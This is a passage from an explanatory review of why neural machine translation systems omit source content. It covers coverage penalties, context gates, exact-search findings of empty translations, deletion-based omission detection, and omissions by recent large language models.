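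The cap at 1 is meant to stop rewarding attention to a source word that already has enough. If no word's total attention comes near the cap, every extra target token lowers the penalty, including the tokens of a repeated phrase. One could leave out the end-of-sentence token and rescale the remaining weights, but then a target token the model generated almost entirely from the prefix would count as covering some source word.

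Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Past and Future for Neural Machine Translation*, got better results on a Transformer without adding up attention weights. At each step, an extra network uses the decoder's current state to sort the source vectors into translated, untranslated and redundant groups. The network is trained with two additional objectives. One trains the translated group to predict the words already written and the untranslated group to predict the words still to come. The other trains both groups to resemble the decoder's own vectors for the same part of the translation.

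This raised average Chinese–English quality from 44.1 to 45.7 BLEU, and human judges found the translations more complete and accurate. Without the two training objectives, the score was 44.9, so about half of the gain came from explicitly teaching the model what it still had to translate. *Dual Past and Future for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) presented a later version of the idea, and human judges found fewer omissions and repetitions in its translations than in those from earlier methods.

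### Changing the balance between source and prefix

A model can also lose source content because the target prefix has too much influence. Halving the prefix's contribution throughout a translation causes endless repetition, so Tu and colleagues let the model adjust the balance between source and prefix at each step. Their context gate z is a vector of learned numbers between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the source's input to the decoder by z and the prefix's input by 1 − z.

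Adding context gates to the recurrent model used in the coverage study raised BLEU from 28.3 to 30.6. Two evaluators compared 200 pairs of translations for how well they conveyed the source, and on average judged the version with gates better in 30 percent of cases and worse in 18 percent. Yet there was no sign that the model was attending to more appropriate words. Measured against human word links, the alignment error rate of its attention weights was 55.5 with the gates and 54.7 without them.

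It is less clear that the gates work by giving the source more influence. The paper says that gate values correlate well with improvement in translation, but their correlation with improvement in conveying the source's content was only 0.07 for short sentences and 0.12 for long ones.

*Regularized Context Gates on Transformer for Machine Translation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) adapted the gates to the Transformer. Without added supervision, the gates favoured the prefix, averaging 0.38. The researchers then used word co-occurrence statistics to label each target word as depending mainly on the source or mainly on the prefix, and trained the gates to follow these labels. The average rose to 0.51 and BLEU improved by about 1.0 over the plain Transformer.

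They also counted the errors that the gates were supposed to fix, where the model's top choice depends on the source and the correct word depends on the prefix, or the reverse. Under forced decoding, these errors fell only from 13.8 to 13.4 percent of words, and the paper says the problem "is only slightly relieved". Most of the 1.0 BLEU gain may have come from something else, such as the 18 million parameters the gates added to a model with 74 million.

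### When the most probable translation is empty

Better attention records won't necessarily prevent omissions if the model gives a complete translation a lower probability than an incomplete one. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) looked for the translation to which a model assigns the highest probability. Beam search can miss it, and there are too many possible translations to check one by one. But every added token lowers a translation's probability, so a search can still find the most probable translation if it abandons any partial translation that is already less probable than the best finished one found so far.

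A standard Transformer gave its highest probability to an empty translation, containing only the end-of-sentence token, for 51.8 percent of 2,169 English–German test sentences. The rate was 25.8 percent for a larger Transformer and 47.7 percent for a recurrent model. With the standard Transformer, the most probable translation was empty for almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens. Exact search, which finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1 BLEU, while beam search scored 30.3 and never produced an empty output.

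For example, if a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. An empty translation is more probable if the model gives the end-of-sentence token a probability of just 0.001 at the first step.

Attention can't explain in any simple way why the model scores the empty output higher than the good translation, because both start from identical attention weights. The same model produced translations of normal length when the search was less thorough.

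Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty translations by requiring each translation to be longer than a quarter of the source, but many of the highest-scoring ones were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times the source's length. These are closer to the omissions that users see, though the finding is about length and doesn't show why a model would skip one word in the middle of a sentence.

Length normalisation restored translations to the proper length. On the roughly half of the test set where the searches finished in time, it raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU. But beam search without normalisation scored 37.0, so the normalised scores still did not identify the best translations.

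*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) attributes the problem to the requirement that the probabilities at each step sum to one. When a translation leaves out a clause, such a model can lower the translation's score only by giving a low probability to the word after the gap, or to the end-of-sentence token, at that step.

### Comparing the full source with a shorter one

The deletion test of Vamvas and Sennrich uses the same kind of probability to look for omissions, but changes the source instead of the translation. It removes a phrase from the source and flags that phrase if the translation becomes more probable.

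One of their pairs has the source "But they haven't played against a team like us" and the translation "Aber sie haben nicht gespielt", which means only "But they haven't played". If the translation's average log-probability is −0.8 with the full source and −0.3 without "against a team like us", the method flags that phrase. If the translation had included "gegen ein Team wie uns", deleting the phrase from the source would have lowered the translation's score, because nothing left in the source would account for those words.

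A parser proposes the phrases to delete, and each must contain a content word such as a noun, main verb, adjective or adverb. English "not" is tagged as a particle, so the method never tests the word by itself and would miss many dropped negations.

To measure accuracy, Vamvas and Sennrich checked whether human raters had marked an omission anywhere in a flagged sentence. The figures are percentages, and the first column is the precision that random flagging would achieve:

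| Direction | Sentences with an omission | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 10.0 | 22.3 | 18.8 |
| Chinese–English | 17.7 | 25.8 | 62.0 |

The precision is about double the chance level for English–German and one and a half times the chance level for Chinese–English. The raters missed some omissions, so the method looks worse than it is. For example, none of them noticed that the translation of a Chinese sentence about 50 applications left out "at present". Some false alarms come from words that need no translation, such as "few" when "in the next few days" becomes "in den nächsten Tagen" (in the next days).

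A detector trained on artificial omissions had an F1 of 95.3 percent on artificial English–German errors but only 10.6 percent on real ones, where the deletion method scored 20.4 percent.

The method also shows that a model's probabilities can reveal an omission even when the model scores the incomplete translation above the complete one. This can happen because detection compares the probability of the same translation given the full and shortened sources, while decoding compares different translations of the full source. Suppose an incomplete translation has a probability of 0.02 given the full source and 0.2 given the shortened one. The tenfold rise indicates an omission. But if the complete translation has a probability of only 0.01 given the full source, a thorough search will still return the incomplete one.

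### Training against incomplete translations

In *Reducing Word Omission Errors in Neural Machine Translation*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2019) deleted words from human translations and trained a translation model to give these damaged versions a lower probability than the originals. They varied the number, frequency and word class of the deleted words. This training reduced omissions in translations from Chinese, German and Russian into English.

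Google's system also had an optional second stage of training, which rewarded whole translations for resembling human ones. After this stage, length normalisation and the coverage penalty raised BLEU by at most 0.2 points, compared with 1.1 without it. The Google paper suggests that the model had learned to attend to the full source. The model may equally have learned to give complete translations a higher probability, and the BLEU scores are consistent with both explanations.

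### Inferring a cause from a repair

Coverage records, length rewards, gates and training on damaged translations have all improved translations that were too short or incomplete. They act on different parts of the model, so the success of one method isn't enough to identify what went wrong.

In the earlier example, a model dropped a negation because three negative wordings split the probability between them. Extra attention to "not" might raise the probability of one of them from 0.22 to 0.4, above the positive wording's 0.35, and restore the negation, even though the original attention was normal.

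A failed repair is also hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues doubted that coverage models would fix dropped negation, because information about the negation cue seemed to reach the decoder anyway. But extra attention to a word might also change nothing because its value vector is too short for the weight to matter.

Retraining weakens the inference further. Tu and colleagues trained all the parameters of their coverage model together with the coverage record, so its encoder and output probabilities may differ from those of the original model. It would be more informative to use the test suggested for dropped negation, which raises the attention on the omitted word and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The test would also need a control that gives the same extra weight to a different source word. If the omitted word returned only when its own weight was raised, it would be much more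 credible that the model had dropped it because too little information came from that position.

### Omissions by large language models

Omission is still a common error in recent systems. In *SiniticMTError* (2025), annotators marked errors in translations from English into several Chinese languages, with one model per language. Omissions made up 14.2 percent of the errors in Mandarin and 21.6 percent in Cantonese.

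The omission rate depends heavily on the model, as the audit of Pali translations showed. But *From Outliers to Errors* counted major errors only in translations that were unusually different from the human versions, so its counts don't show how often omissions occur overall.

Translating long documents one segment at a time helps. *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. When the model translated whole documents at once, its output for the ten longest was clearly shorter than the human translations. The gap shrank when it translated each segment separately or as successive turns of a conversation. This comparison infers omissions from length, so it would not detect a dropped "not". Translating by segment leaves the model's weights and attention mechanism unchanged, but shorter inputs change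 the attention along with the rest of the model's computation, so the result also doesn't establish what caused the omissions.

Other work trains the model to prefer complete translations, much as Yang and colleagues did in 2019. *M2PO* takes this approach and notes that the alternative, using word alignment as a constraint in training, ties the translation more closely to the source words but often lowers its overall quality. Tu and colleagues saw the same trade-off with their additional training penalty in 2016.
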